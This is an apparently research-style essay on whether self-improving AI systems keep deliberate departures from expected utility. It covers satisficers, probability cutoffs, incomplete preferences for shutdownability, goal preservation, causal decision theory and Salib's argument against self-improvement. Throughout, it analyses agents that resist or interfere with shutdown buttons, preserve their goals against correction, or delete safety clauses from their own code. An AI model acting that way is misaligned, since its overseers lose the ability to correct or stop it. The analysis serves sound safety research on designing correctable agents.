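# Designed departures from expected utility in self-improving AI: protected values or repairable errors

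## The parts of an agent and the ways a designer can depart from expected utility

Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to one's ends. A decision-maker values an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the products. The rational choice is the option with the highest total. AI researchers commonly use an agent that chooses this way, an expected-utility maximiser, as their idealised model of a capable AI system. Some of them would rather not build one and propose designed departures, which are deliberate deviations from expected-utility maximisation, usually for safety. For example, an agent might accept an option that is "good enough", or have no preference between shutting down and carrying on.

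A departure of this kind may not last if the system can rewrite its own code or build its successors. Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that designers of highly capable systems must give the system a safety property at the start and also make sure that the system will have no motive to remove that property later. People trying to improve themselves generally try to keep their values and correct their mistakes. If a self-improving AI system does the same, whether it keeps a designed departure will depend on whether it counts the departure as a value or a mistake, and that may depend on which part of the system contains the departure.

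### Expected utility and its axioms

Decision theorists write a risky option as a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose that a lottery L has outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and that an agent's utility function u assigns a number to every outcome. Then

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a lottery with a 50% chance of winning $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. If an agent's utility is the number of dollars, the lottery's expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180, and the agent prefers it to a certain $175. A second agent's utility is the square root of the dollars, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. For this agent, the lottery has an expected utility of about 13.0 and the certain $175 has a utility of about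 13.2, so it takes the certain money. Both agents maximise expected utility, so the second agent's caution about money is not a departure from the theory.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the formula follows from four conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
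- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent. If no utility function can represent an agent's preferences among lotteries, those preferences must violate at least one axiom.

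### Preferences, inference and choice rule

An agent of this kind has three parts, and a designer can alter each separately. Its preferences rank outcomes and lotteries, and a utility function is one way to write them down. Its inference starts from a prior (the probabilities the agent holds before seeing any evidence) and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. Its choice rule turns preferences and probabilities into an action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses the statistician Leonard Savage's version of the split between preferences and inference, in which a probability p expresses the agent's beliefs about the world and a utility u expresses its "taste" for outcomes. The choice rule is easy to overlook because expected utility theory has only one, which is to take the option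 with the highest expected utility.

A designer who wants an agent to stop at "good enough" can replace the rule of maximizing expected utility with what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A satisficing agent accepts an option that reaches its aspiration level, as a person looking for an apartment stops at one that is good enough. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), this is more than a low-effort approximation to finding the best option, because the target is a range of acceptable outcomes.

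The safety case for such a rule starts with the harms that a utility function can leave out. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in an abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes a maximiser that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Giving the maximiser a modest goal does not solve the problem. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) considers a maximiser whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still raise the probability that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, so it tests them repeatedly and keeps acquiring resources for further tests as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. These problems motivate changing the decision rule itself, so that the agent stops looking for improvements once it finds an acceptable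 option.

A deliberately distorted probability is a departure in inference. One old proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The standard illustration is the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible length of the game adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected payment, and since the length has no limit, the expected payment is infinite. An agent that sets every probability below one in a thousand to zero counts only the first nine tosses and values the game at $9. Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail* recommends a similar cutoff for AI agents, so that nobody can manipulate them with a tiny chance of an enormous reward. A designer could also distort probabilities about shutdown. An agent that is falsely certain that nothing it does affects its off switch sees no gain in guarding the switch.

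The cutoff also shows that the same departure can be built into different parts of an agent. An agent might believe that the improbable outcome has probability zero. Or it might correctly believe that the probability is one in a billion, but have a choice rule that drops such outcomes before calculating expected utility. The two agents behave alike in the St. Petersburg game, but only the first has a false belief that it could discover and correct.

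In the remaining part, a designer can depart from expected utility by leaving the agent's preferences incomplete. The main use of incomplete preferences in AI safety is to address the shutdown problem, which Benavoli and colleagues state as the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise works competently. They report a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that shows why this is difficult. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer either that the button be pressed or that it stay unpressed, and will try to bring about the outcome it prefers.

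Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible course of events up to shutdown. Such an agent cares how well it does within any given lifespan but has no preference between a short lifespan and a long one. He proves that this condition, with some others, yields an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable the different lifespans are. The gap in the agent's preferences therefore makes it act rather like an agent with distorted beliefs.

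A small improvement to one option breaks indifference but not a gap in the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one, and someone makes the late one slightly better, say by one extra paperclip. By transitivity the agent now strictly prefers the late shutdown, so it has a reason to interfere with the button. If the agent instead had a gap in its preferences between the two shutdowns, the gap would remain after the paperclip was added. Philosophers know this pattern from ordinary life. Someone who cannot rank a military career against the priesthood will usually still be unable to rank them after a small rise in army pay.

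### Two ways to put a departure into the preferences

A designer can build a departure from expected utility into an agent's preferences in two ways, and the resulting agents have different prospects under self-improvement.

The designer can write the departure as an unusual utility function. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) does this for Simon's aspiration level by assigning utility 1 to every outcome above the level and 0 to every other outcome. With a level of $150, the lottery from the start of this section has an expected utility of 0.5, because half the time it pays only $100, and the certain $175 has an expected utility of 1. This agent is indifferent between a certain $175 and a certain million, and it satisfies all four axioms. It is a coherent maximiser of the probability of exceeding the level, so if nothing else figures in its utility, it will do whatever it can to raise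 a 99% chance to 99.9%. Bostrom's paperclip-counting agent has the same structure. Rewriting "good enough" as a utility function therefore doesn't preserve the restraint the designer wanted from it.

Other departures survive the rewriting better. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that care about respecting human preferences. Such an agent can be indifferent between pressing its button and preventing the press when nobody has asked for anything. Once a human has requested a shutdown, it is no longer indifferent, because only one of the two actions respects the request. The agent can behave this way without violating any axiom, as long as its utility function ranges over histories detailed enough to include the request.

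*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent by its belief, its utility function and its policy, which is the full mapping from what the agent has experienced to what it does next. In the standard setting without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives full utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and none otherwise. Even a lazy or muddled agent can therefore be described as maximising utility. The construction proves that such a description exists, but not that the agent evaluates anything by it.

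The alternative is to let the preference relation violate an axiom, so that no utility function over outcomes fits. For example, Thornley's kind of agent might compare three trajectories. In X it makes five paperclips and shuts down early; in Y it makes ten and shuts down late; in Y+ it makes eleven and shuts down at the same late time. The agent prefers Y+ to Y, but has no preference between X and Y or between X and Y+. A utility function would have to give X the same number as Y, and the same number as Y+, because different numbers would imply a preference. Y and Y+ would then have equal numbers, although the agent prefers Y+.

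An agent with incomplete preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the economist Robert Aumann in 1962. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. When the functions disagree, the agent still has to act, but the axioms no longer determine how. Suppose the set has two functions, one ranking three options A, B, C from best to worst and the other ranking them C, B, A. A rule that forbids an option only when both functions rank some particular alternative above it permits all three. A rule that permits only options that at least one function ranks top excludes B. A designer who makes an agent's preferences incomplete therefore also has to write a new choice rule, so the departure changes two parts of the agent.

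A designer might also give up axioms other than completeness, such as continuity. Benavoli and colleagues rank a shutdown instruction above the agent's ordinary task, so that no gain on the task can make up for evading the instruction. Obeying with poor results on the task then ranks between obeying with good results and evading. Continuity requires some gamble between those two outcomes to be exactly as good as obeying with poor results, but any gamble with even a tiny chance of evading is worse.

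### What a self-improving agent has reason to keep

Bostrom gives the usual argument for expecting an agent to preserve its goals, a tendency he calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake; an intelligent agent will constantly drop and replace its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom also lists circumstances in which an agent might change even a final goal. It may want to show others that it has committed itself to keeping its promises, or it may respond to other people's preferences about its goals. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may also delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to make a difference.

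Cognitive enhancement, in the same paper, means improvement in an agent's rationality and intelligence. Better reasoning makes almost any goal easier to reach, so agents with very different goals have a reason to seek it. It is the central case of capability improvement, a change meant to make an agent better at reaching its goals without altering them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, had made the stronger claim that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour. Bostrom is more guarded. A bookmaker can offer an agent with incoherent probabilities a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but an agent that never expects to meet the bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by staying incoherent and may save some effort. An error can therefore persist because repairing it is not worth the effort.

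Two further terms, from work on agents that choose their own successors, describe the outcome of such reasoning. A successor is whatever will act later in the agent's place, whether its modified self, a copy or another system that it builds. A feature is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it would approve a successor that has it too. It is reflectively stable if the agent would approve only successors that have it. In *Reflective stability*, an entry for the online encyclopaedia Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the paperclip maximiser as an example of stability, since it would build only other paperclip maximisers, and the satisficer as an example of consistency without stability. Neither term implies that a feature is desirable, as the paperclip maximiser shows. Consistency is also a weak guarantee for a safeguard, because an agent willing to pass the safeguard on may be just as willing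 to build a successor without it.

### The simple thesis

Together, goal-content integrity and cognitive enhancement suggest that a self-improving agent protects a departure from expected utility if and only if the departure is in its preferences. Goal-content integrity supports the "if" half. An agent judges any proposed change by its present preferences, and a change to those preferences will usually look bad by that standard. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, gives the example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees the killings and does not want them. Cognitive enhancement supports the "only if" half. Beliefs and choice rules are tools for getting what the agent prefers, so an agent that notices a fault in one has a reason to fix it.

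Both halves are open to doubt. Yudkowsky agrees that a self-improving system would correct some faults without help, such as a failure to understand general relativity or to win at poker. But he does not think this extends to everything outside the preferences. An agent that reasons from a prior will by default want successors with the same prior, or with that prior updated on evidence, and he finds that agents with some decision theories appear to keep those too. If so, a deep enough distortion in inference or in the choice rule could survive any amount of self-improvement, and "only if" is false.

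The "if" half is most secure when the designer has written the departure as a utility function, because the agent then has a definite quantity to protect. It is less clear for incomplete preferences. Gandhi has something to lose by taking the pill, but an agent with no preference between X and Y would lose nothing it now prefers to have by forming a preference, unless it also has some preference about its own preferences. Goal-content integrity may therefore give it no reason to keep its preferences incomplete.

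## Arguments over which parts a self-improving agent protects

The simple thesis joins two claims that Omohundro defended in talks and a paper in 2007 and 2008. He argued that a self-improving agent will guard its utility function and will remove its own irrationalities unless doing so would take too many resources. He meant both claims to apply to almost any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, whether it was built with neural networks, theorem provers or evolutionary algorithms. Later writers questioned whether an agent would want to remove its irrationalities, or would even recognise them.

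### Omohundro's two claims

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that an agent has a strong reason to make its algorithms more efficient, because it will perform better from then on. But a change that subtly alters its goals also lasts, and by the agent's present standards it could spoil everything the agent does afterwards. The agent therefore has a reason to study itself closely before it edits anything. It also has a reason to write its goals down explicitly, since its programmers may have buried them in a complicated algorithm. Future versions of the agent will make their own edits, and they can serve the present goals only if they know what those goals are.

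Once the goals are explicit, the agent has something definite to protect. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, and it then works against what it used to want. An agent that foresees this will try to prevent it, for example by locking copies of its utility function in safe places.

The claim about irrationalities relies on the expected utility theorem, which Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from axioms that a rational agent ought to accept. Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, grants that an AI system with a complicated history need not obey any axioms, so he argues from wasted resources instead. Everything an agent does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). He calls a feature of an agent a vulnerability if it uses up these resources without benefit by the agent's own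 standards. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will keep driving between the three cities, burning fuel without improving its position. Other vulnerabilities appear when the agent bets on a roulette wheel or a horse race and meets a bookmaker like the one in Bostrom's example. An agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

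Animals have vulnerabilities too, and evolution removes only the ones that matter in situations that occur. Omohundro recalls a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew into the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Its ancestors had not lived among such bumpers, so natural selection had no chance to remove the flaw. A self-improving system can look for flaws in its design before anyone exploits them, and it has an incentive to remove each one it finds. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro added that removal must not be "too expensive in terms of resources".

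These claims do not fully support the simple thesis. Omohundro expects an agent to protect its utility function but to get rid of circular preferences, even though those are preferences too. On his account, an agent would keep a departure written as a utility function, but one that breaks an axiom may count as an irrationality even if it is part of the agent's preferences. It is unclear how this applies to Thornley's kind of agent, which has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. Such an agent might exchange a late shutdown with eleven paperclips for an early one with five, then exchange that for a late one with ten, and end up one paperclip worse off. Whether it would make both exchanges depends on its choice rule, so the gap in its preferences is not a vulnerability by itself.

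Omohundro also describes agents that would change their utility functions. One agent's utility is the length of time that its stored utility function equals zero. It does best by overwriting that function, though he doubts that anyone would want to build such a system. Another agent, also on Bostrom's list, trims its utility function to save storage. He finds a third case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at a cost to itself, and reveal that desire to deter its opponents. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020) extends the strategic case. If other agents can partly observe an AI system's utility function and respond to it, the system can gain by changing the function to influence them. In very competitive environments, such systems might all end up with nearly the same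 utility function.

Two of these exceptions could matter for a designed departure. A safety clause in a utility function is likely to be complicated and to apply only rarely. An agent that is confident nobody will ever ask it to shut down might therefore delete the clause about shutdown requests to save storage. An agent might also bargain a departure away if others offered better terms to agents without it. Omohundro thinks the storage case is unlikely to arise, but it shows that putting a departure in the utility function does not protect it absolutely.

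### Whether an agent would want to become a maximiser

The expected utility theorem describes an agent without vulnerabilities, but it does not imply that an agent with some vulnerabilities will want to remove them. Stuart Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 5*, which draws on a paper he wrote with Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, separates a weak version of Omohundro's thesis from a strong one. Armstrong accepts the weak version, that an AI system could turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser, since each step might make it better at reaching its goal. He does not accept the strong version, that a typical system very probably would, and gives several reasons why it might stop short.

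One reason an agent might not become a maximiser is that no real agent can calculate the expected utility of every action, so it would get only part of the benefit. Another, which resembles Bostrom's point about the bookmaker, is that an agent can be exploitable in theory without losing much in practice. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they don't generally lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An AI system that could keep its losses this small would have little reason to change. A maximiser would not accept even small avoidable losses, but the agent deciding whether to become one is not yet a maximiser. Armstrong adds that agents in a group might all agree to give up some individual rationality for the sake of cohesion.

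His remaining reason is that becoming a maximiser could endanger the agent's own values. A maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that started without a utility function would have to write one, and might leave out something it cares about. It could then lose that thing permanently, and the danger would grow as its successors became more capable. Omohundro's two claims therefore conflict, because the repair that would make the agent rational could also damage its goals. An agent that doesn't understand itself well may decide not to risk it.

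Armstrong also points to people as possible counterexamples, since they are not expected-utility maximisers and some of them avoid becoming more rational. He quotes the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit make a person fitter to act for Satan. One commenter replies that people who give up some rationality for pleasure are only trading a means for an end, like people who spend their earnings on a trip to Tahiti. Taking the trip hardly shows that they had no reason to earn the money. That reply seems right, but it also implies that an agent will leave a flaw in place when repairing it would mean giving up something it wants more.

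Omohundro's condition that a repair must be worth the resources it takes allows for the same thing, so the disagreement is largely about how often that condition is met. Armstrong thinks the case for repair is strongest in a competitive environment, where other agents are likely to exploit whatever they can. A departure that is safe in an AI system with few rivals might therefore not last in one that constantly trades against them.

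### Faults that correct themselves and faults that do not

Even if repairs took no effort, an agent would make only those it judged to be improvements. Yudkowsky calls a property a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom" if it can take several values and an AI system with any one of them would, other things being equal, choose to keep the value it has. His standard example is the utility function. Just as Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him a killer, a paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it care about people. Neither is mistaken about what its pill does, so further learning would not make their goals converge.

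By contrast, Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving system that crashes whenever it sees a picture of a dolphin would correct this fault without help, because crashing gets in the way of almost any goal and the system can find out that it crashes. This is one reason he gives that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studies decision theory and not computer vision. A sufficiently advanced system will in some sense fix its own mistakes in vision, but he thinks that mistakes in its decision theory may remain.

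He claims that an agent will by default want successors with its own prior. It would want this because it uses its own probabilities to predict what a possible successor will do and how well that will turn out. A successor with a different prior would act on probabilities that the agent considers wrong, so the agent would expect it to make bad bets.

Evidence can still wear away some distortions. By Bayes' rule, an agent that observes evidence E should change its probability for a hypothesis H to

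P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose H is the hypothesis that the agent's actions can affect its off switch, and a designer sets P(H) at one in a million. After six independent observations, each ten times as likely if H is true as if it is false, the agent will consider H about as likely as not. If the designer sets P(H) at exactly zero, the numerator in Bayes' rule is always zero, so no observation the agent considered possible will change its mind. If the agent observes something it had considered impossible, the denominator, P(E), is also zero. The rule then gives no answer, and the designer can't rely on it to predict what the agent will believe.

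The durability of priors is a problem when nobody wanted the prior. Yudkowsky's example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets an agent to hand something over by mentioning an astronomically large payoff. If the agent's prior does not make such payoffs improbable enough, their size dominates its calculation of expected utility. Its designers would call this a bug, but the agent may think its calculation is correct and see nothing to repair. One reader suggests having the system defer to human judgement about its prior and decision theory, which would give it a reason to change them.

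### The causal decision theorist's successor

An agent can also find it hard to repair the part of its choice rule that works out what would follow from each action. In causal decision theory, or CDT, an agent holds fixed everything that happened before its choice and considers only what the choice would cause. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which an alien called Omega, which has never been known to predict wrongly, presents a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what is already in box B, so it gets $1,000 more by taking both. Omega predicted this and left box B empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

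Now suppose that Omega makes its prediction at 7:30 and the agent chooses at 8:00. At 7:00, the agent can still influence the prediction. It gets $1,000,000 if it makes sure that it will take only box B and $1,000 if it does nothing, so it would pay up to $999,000 to control its later choice. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a CDT agent that pays an assistant to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. At 8:00, the same agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away, because Omega has already either filled box B or left it empty.

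An agent that can rewrite itself doesn't need the assistant, because at 7:00 it can replace its decision theory with one that will take only box B. Decision theorists call the replacement "son of CDT". It doesn't take one box in every version of Newcomb's problem, even though agents that always take one box end up richer. Suppose a second Omega made its prediction at 6:00. Nothing the agent does at 7:00 can change what is in that Omega's boxes, so by its own causal reasoning, a successor that takes both will get $1,000 more than a successor that takes one. The agent therefore builds a successor that takes only box B if the prediction came after the rewrite and both boxes if it came before. A comment on *Can you control the past* describes the general result that son of CDT continues to neglect correlations that existed before the self-modification.

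A CDT agent does repair its choice rule, as the simple thesis predicts, but only where the rule looks faulty by CDT's own standards. An agent that started with a different decision theory would end up with a different rule. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses a whole policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation, and it can take into account the policy's connection with predictions that Omega made long ago. Yudkowsky thinks that son of CDT and updateless decision theory both seem to be reflectively consistent, in different ways. If he is right, a system may never come to reject a decision theory that its designers dislike.

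There is also no agreement that CDT is mistaken. Arbital quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who imagines a causal decision theorist called Rachel. She can admit to wishing she were the type of person who leaves the $1,000, because Omega gives such people better options. She still thinks she should take the money, given the options she has. An agent like Rachel can know that others end up richer without concluding that it reasons badly.

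### An illustration with three agents

A made-up example helps compare departures in an agent's preferences, inference and choice rule. An agent can take 50 units of some good for sure, or a gamble with a 1% chance of 10,000 units and otherwise nothing. A plain maximiser of expected units would take the gamble, because its expected value is 100 units, but three other agents choose the sure 50.

Agent A's utility function is min(x, 50), so units beyond the fiftieth add no utility. It values the sure option at 50 and the gamble at 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Agent B values every unit equally but rounds any probability under 2% down to zero, so it considers the gamble worthless. Agent C also values every unit equally and has accurate probabilities, but it takes the first option on its list worth at least 50 units, and the sure option comes first.

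Someone now offers each agent a patch that would make it simply maximise expected units. For simplicity, suppose each agent expects to be offered the gamble once more and knows that its patched successor would take it.

| Agent | Location of the departure | Value of staying as it is | Value of the patch | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Preferences | 50 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| B, using its own probabilities | Inference | 50 | 0 | Refuses |
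| B, checking its probabilities against records | Inference | Not compared | Not compared | Stops rounding |
| C | Choice rule | 50 | 100 | May accept or refuse |

Agent A refuses because the patched successor would do badly by A's utility function. This is the Gandhi pill with numbers.

Agent B also refuses if it evaluates the patch with its rounded probabilities, which make the successor's gamble look worthless. But it might judge changes to its forecasting by how well the forecasts fit past records. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded gambles of this kind paid out. B's rounded forecasts gave all 100 wins a probability of zero, so a forecast of 1% fits the data better. If B adopts the better forecast, it loses the rounding and values the gamble at 100 units, and nothing else in its design keeps it from gambling.

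The records are stronger or weaker evidence against B depending on how B scores them. Under average squared error, rounding scores 0.0100 and the accurate forecast scores 0.0099, so even a slight drawback to the patch might outweigh the improvement. Under a logarithmic score, assigning zero probability to something that happens gets an infinite penalty.

Agent C applies its choice rule to the patch. Staying as it is leads to 50 units, and accepting leads to an expected 100. Both are good enough, so C takes whichever comes first on its list. The rule permits the patch without requiring it, but repeated offers may be enough to end C's departure from expected utility. If a coin toss decides the order each time, C has about one chance in a thousand of turning down ten offers in a row. Once it accepts, it becomes a maximiser and has no reason to change back.

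In each case, it matters whether the agent uses the departure to judge the patch. A always uses its utility function, because that is how it decides what counts as an improvement. B uses its rounding only if it relies on its own probabilities instead of the records. But an agent can use a departure to judge a patch and still not protect it. C uses its rule to decide whether to accept the patch, and the rule gives it no reason to refuse. Similarly, a CDT agent uses CDT when it decides to replace CDT.

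Moving B's cutoff to the choice rule makes it harder to remove. An agent that knows the chance of winning is 1%, but drops that chance before calculating, refuses the patch as B does. Checking its forecasts against the records changes nothing, because the forecasts are already accurate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if an agent protected its departures simply according to how close they are to its values.

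But the cutoff has a weakness in either location. Suppose the agent expects to face the same choice three times and applies the cutoff to its possible final totals. The probability of winning exactly once in three gambles is 3 × 0.01 × 0.99², or about 2.9%, which is above the cutoff. The agent therefore accepts the patch, because it now values the patched successor at about 294 units, compared with 150 for staying as it is. Agent A would refuse however many choices it expected, because the sure option already gives it the highest utility it can have.

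### Reasons not to self-improve at all

Omohundro thinks that an agent will be careful about self-modification because it might change its goals by accident. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that the same danger would give most AI systems able to improve themselves good reasons to decline altogether. People worry that a more capable AI system could have goals that conflict with theirs, and Salib thinks an AI considering a more capable successor ought to have the same worry.

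Salib imagines a paperclip-making system that wants to build a better one. If it gives the new system a copy of its own objective, which credits a system only for the paperclips it makes itself, it creates a more capable competitor for the world's steel. It could instead have the two systems share one objective function, so that a success for either counts as a success for both. Even this may fail because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal during training that merely correlates with the one its trainers rewarded. In an experiment that Salib cites, researchers trained an AI system to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

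The paperclip maker may have picked up a goal in the same way. If training rewarded it for bending metal into paperclips, it might now care about bending metal for its own sake. A successor trained on the same objective might discover that casting is more efficient and come to care about casting instead. Although the successor would make more paperclips, the original would regard it as a failure. The original can't simply copy its goals across, because they are spread across billions of parameters that it doesn't know how to interpret.

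Whether a system would act on this worry depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib expects recognition of the danger to come first, since most people can follow the argument and very few can advance the state of the art in AI. He expects alignment to come last, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with the right goals. A system that develops in this order will hold off on improving itself until it has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human-level ability if the AI systems have any say in it, but acknowledges that human developers could keep improving them anyway.

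If Salib is right, an AI system might keep a designed departure that it considers a mistake, because removing it could require retraining, which could change the system's goals. This risk would best protect a departure that is spread through a neural network along with everything else the system has learned. It would give less protection to a departure like B's cutoff if that were a single line of code, which the system could delete without retraining. It would also give little protection in an agent like C, which is content with any acceptable future and so has less reason to worry about a small risk to its goals.

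The protection would probably be temporary as well. By Salib's own argument, a system that learns how to align its successors no longer has this reason to hold back. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggests that an AI system might find a way to build a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. It also argues that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways that people would like. Accidents are also hard to reverse. In a shorter version of his argument, Salib points out that a successor whose goals had drifted would want to keep its new goals. If a system's preferences lost a designed departure from expected utility in this way, the system would have no reason of its own to restore it.

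## What happens to satisficers, quantilizers and agents with incomplete preferences

Researchers have proposed several kinds of agent that stop short of maximising, and for some of them we can work out how the agent would respond to a chance to rewrite itself. Satisficers and quantilizers depart from expected utility in their choice rule, while agents with incomplete preferences depart from it in their preferences, though they need an unusual choice rule too. None of these agents neatly fits the simple thesis, which implies that satisficers and quantilizers would remove their departures and agents with incomplete preferences would keep theirs.

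### Satisficers

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes an agent that only needs its expected utility to reach a target. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is 9. When it is 90% sure that it has made ten, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and it can stop. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip counter, it has no reason to keep checking that it made ten.

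Armstrong argues that such an agent has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so in general

E(U, if a maximiser of U acts) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer for U acts).

A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could instead become a maximiser, which would then carry out that strategy or a better one. If the system can easily edit its own code, becoming a maximiser may take less work than carrying out the strategy itself. Armstrong allows an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers.

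The inequality shows that whenever a satisficer's original strategy is good enough, becoming a maximiser is too, so its rule allows either. Agent C's rule in the 50-unit example likewise permitted the patch but did not favour it. One commenter on Armstrong's post asked why a satisficer whose prospects already met the target wouldn't be satisfied to stay as it was. Another suggested that a satisficer could act like a maximiser when it needed to, without rewriting anything.

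A commenter called BruceyB answered with a case in which the rewrite is necessary. Sally is a satisficer with a target of 9 on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, or 10 if she refuses the 9. Sally knows before the toss that she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Her expected utility is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and has an expected utility of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally can reach her target only by changing herself before the toss.

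Yudkowsky's description of satisficers as reflectively consistent therefore has exceptions, since Sally would not approve a successor exactly like herself. She has to abandon her rule for one choice, but becoming a maximiser is only one of several ways to do that. For example, a satisficer with a target of 10 would also refuse the 9, so it would give her the same expected utility as a maximiser would.

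Sally's trouble comes from deciding one move at a time, as another commenter noticed. If she chose a whole strategy before the toss and stuck to it, she would refuse the 9, because no other strategy reaches her target. Armstrong took this to mean that satisficers of this sort would already behave like maximisers in many situations. He added that one with limited foresight might turn itself into a maximiser as a precaution. But a satisficer doesn't always have to choose as a maximiser would. If losing the toss paid 9 paperclips, accepting the first prize would be worth 9 and refusing it 9.5. Both strategies meet the target, so Sally could choose between them by whatever tie-breaking rule her designer gave her.

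### A threshold in the utility function, and a ceiling

Some commenters thought Armstrong had created the problem by leaving the target out of the utility function. If Sally values paperclips only up to the ninth, her expected utility is 8.5 whether she plans to accept the first prize or refuse it, so she has no reason to rewrite herself. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. Since satisficers on his own definition tend to become maximisers, he considered the remaining dispute to be about words.

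The two definitions still lead to different behaviour. A gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips produces 10 in expectation, so Armstrong's satisficer finds it acceptable. An agent that places no value on paperclips after the ninth gives the gamble an expected utility of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and would much rather have nine for certain. Moving the threshold into the utility function makes the agent less willing to take long shots, but also gives it the same motive as Bostrom's paperclip counter.

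The commenter who argued hardest for moving the threshold said that an agent will see anything outside its utility function as an unnecessary imposition and ignore it if it can. That is close to the simple thesis, but it does not describe Armstrong's satisficer, which has no reason to reject its threshold but has too many ways to meet it. In one of several posts from spring 2015, listed on the forum LessWrong under the tag *Satisficer*, Armstrong concluded that the main problem with satisficers is their undefined behaviour. He imagines a satisficer that can meet its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, but it could also first turn itself into a maximiser of almost anything, or send out a machine to convert the universe into cream cheese. All of these meet the target, so a designer who wants restraint has to specify it separately.

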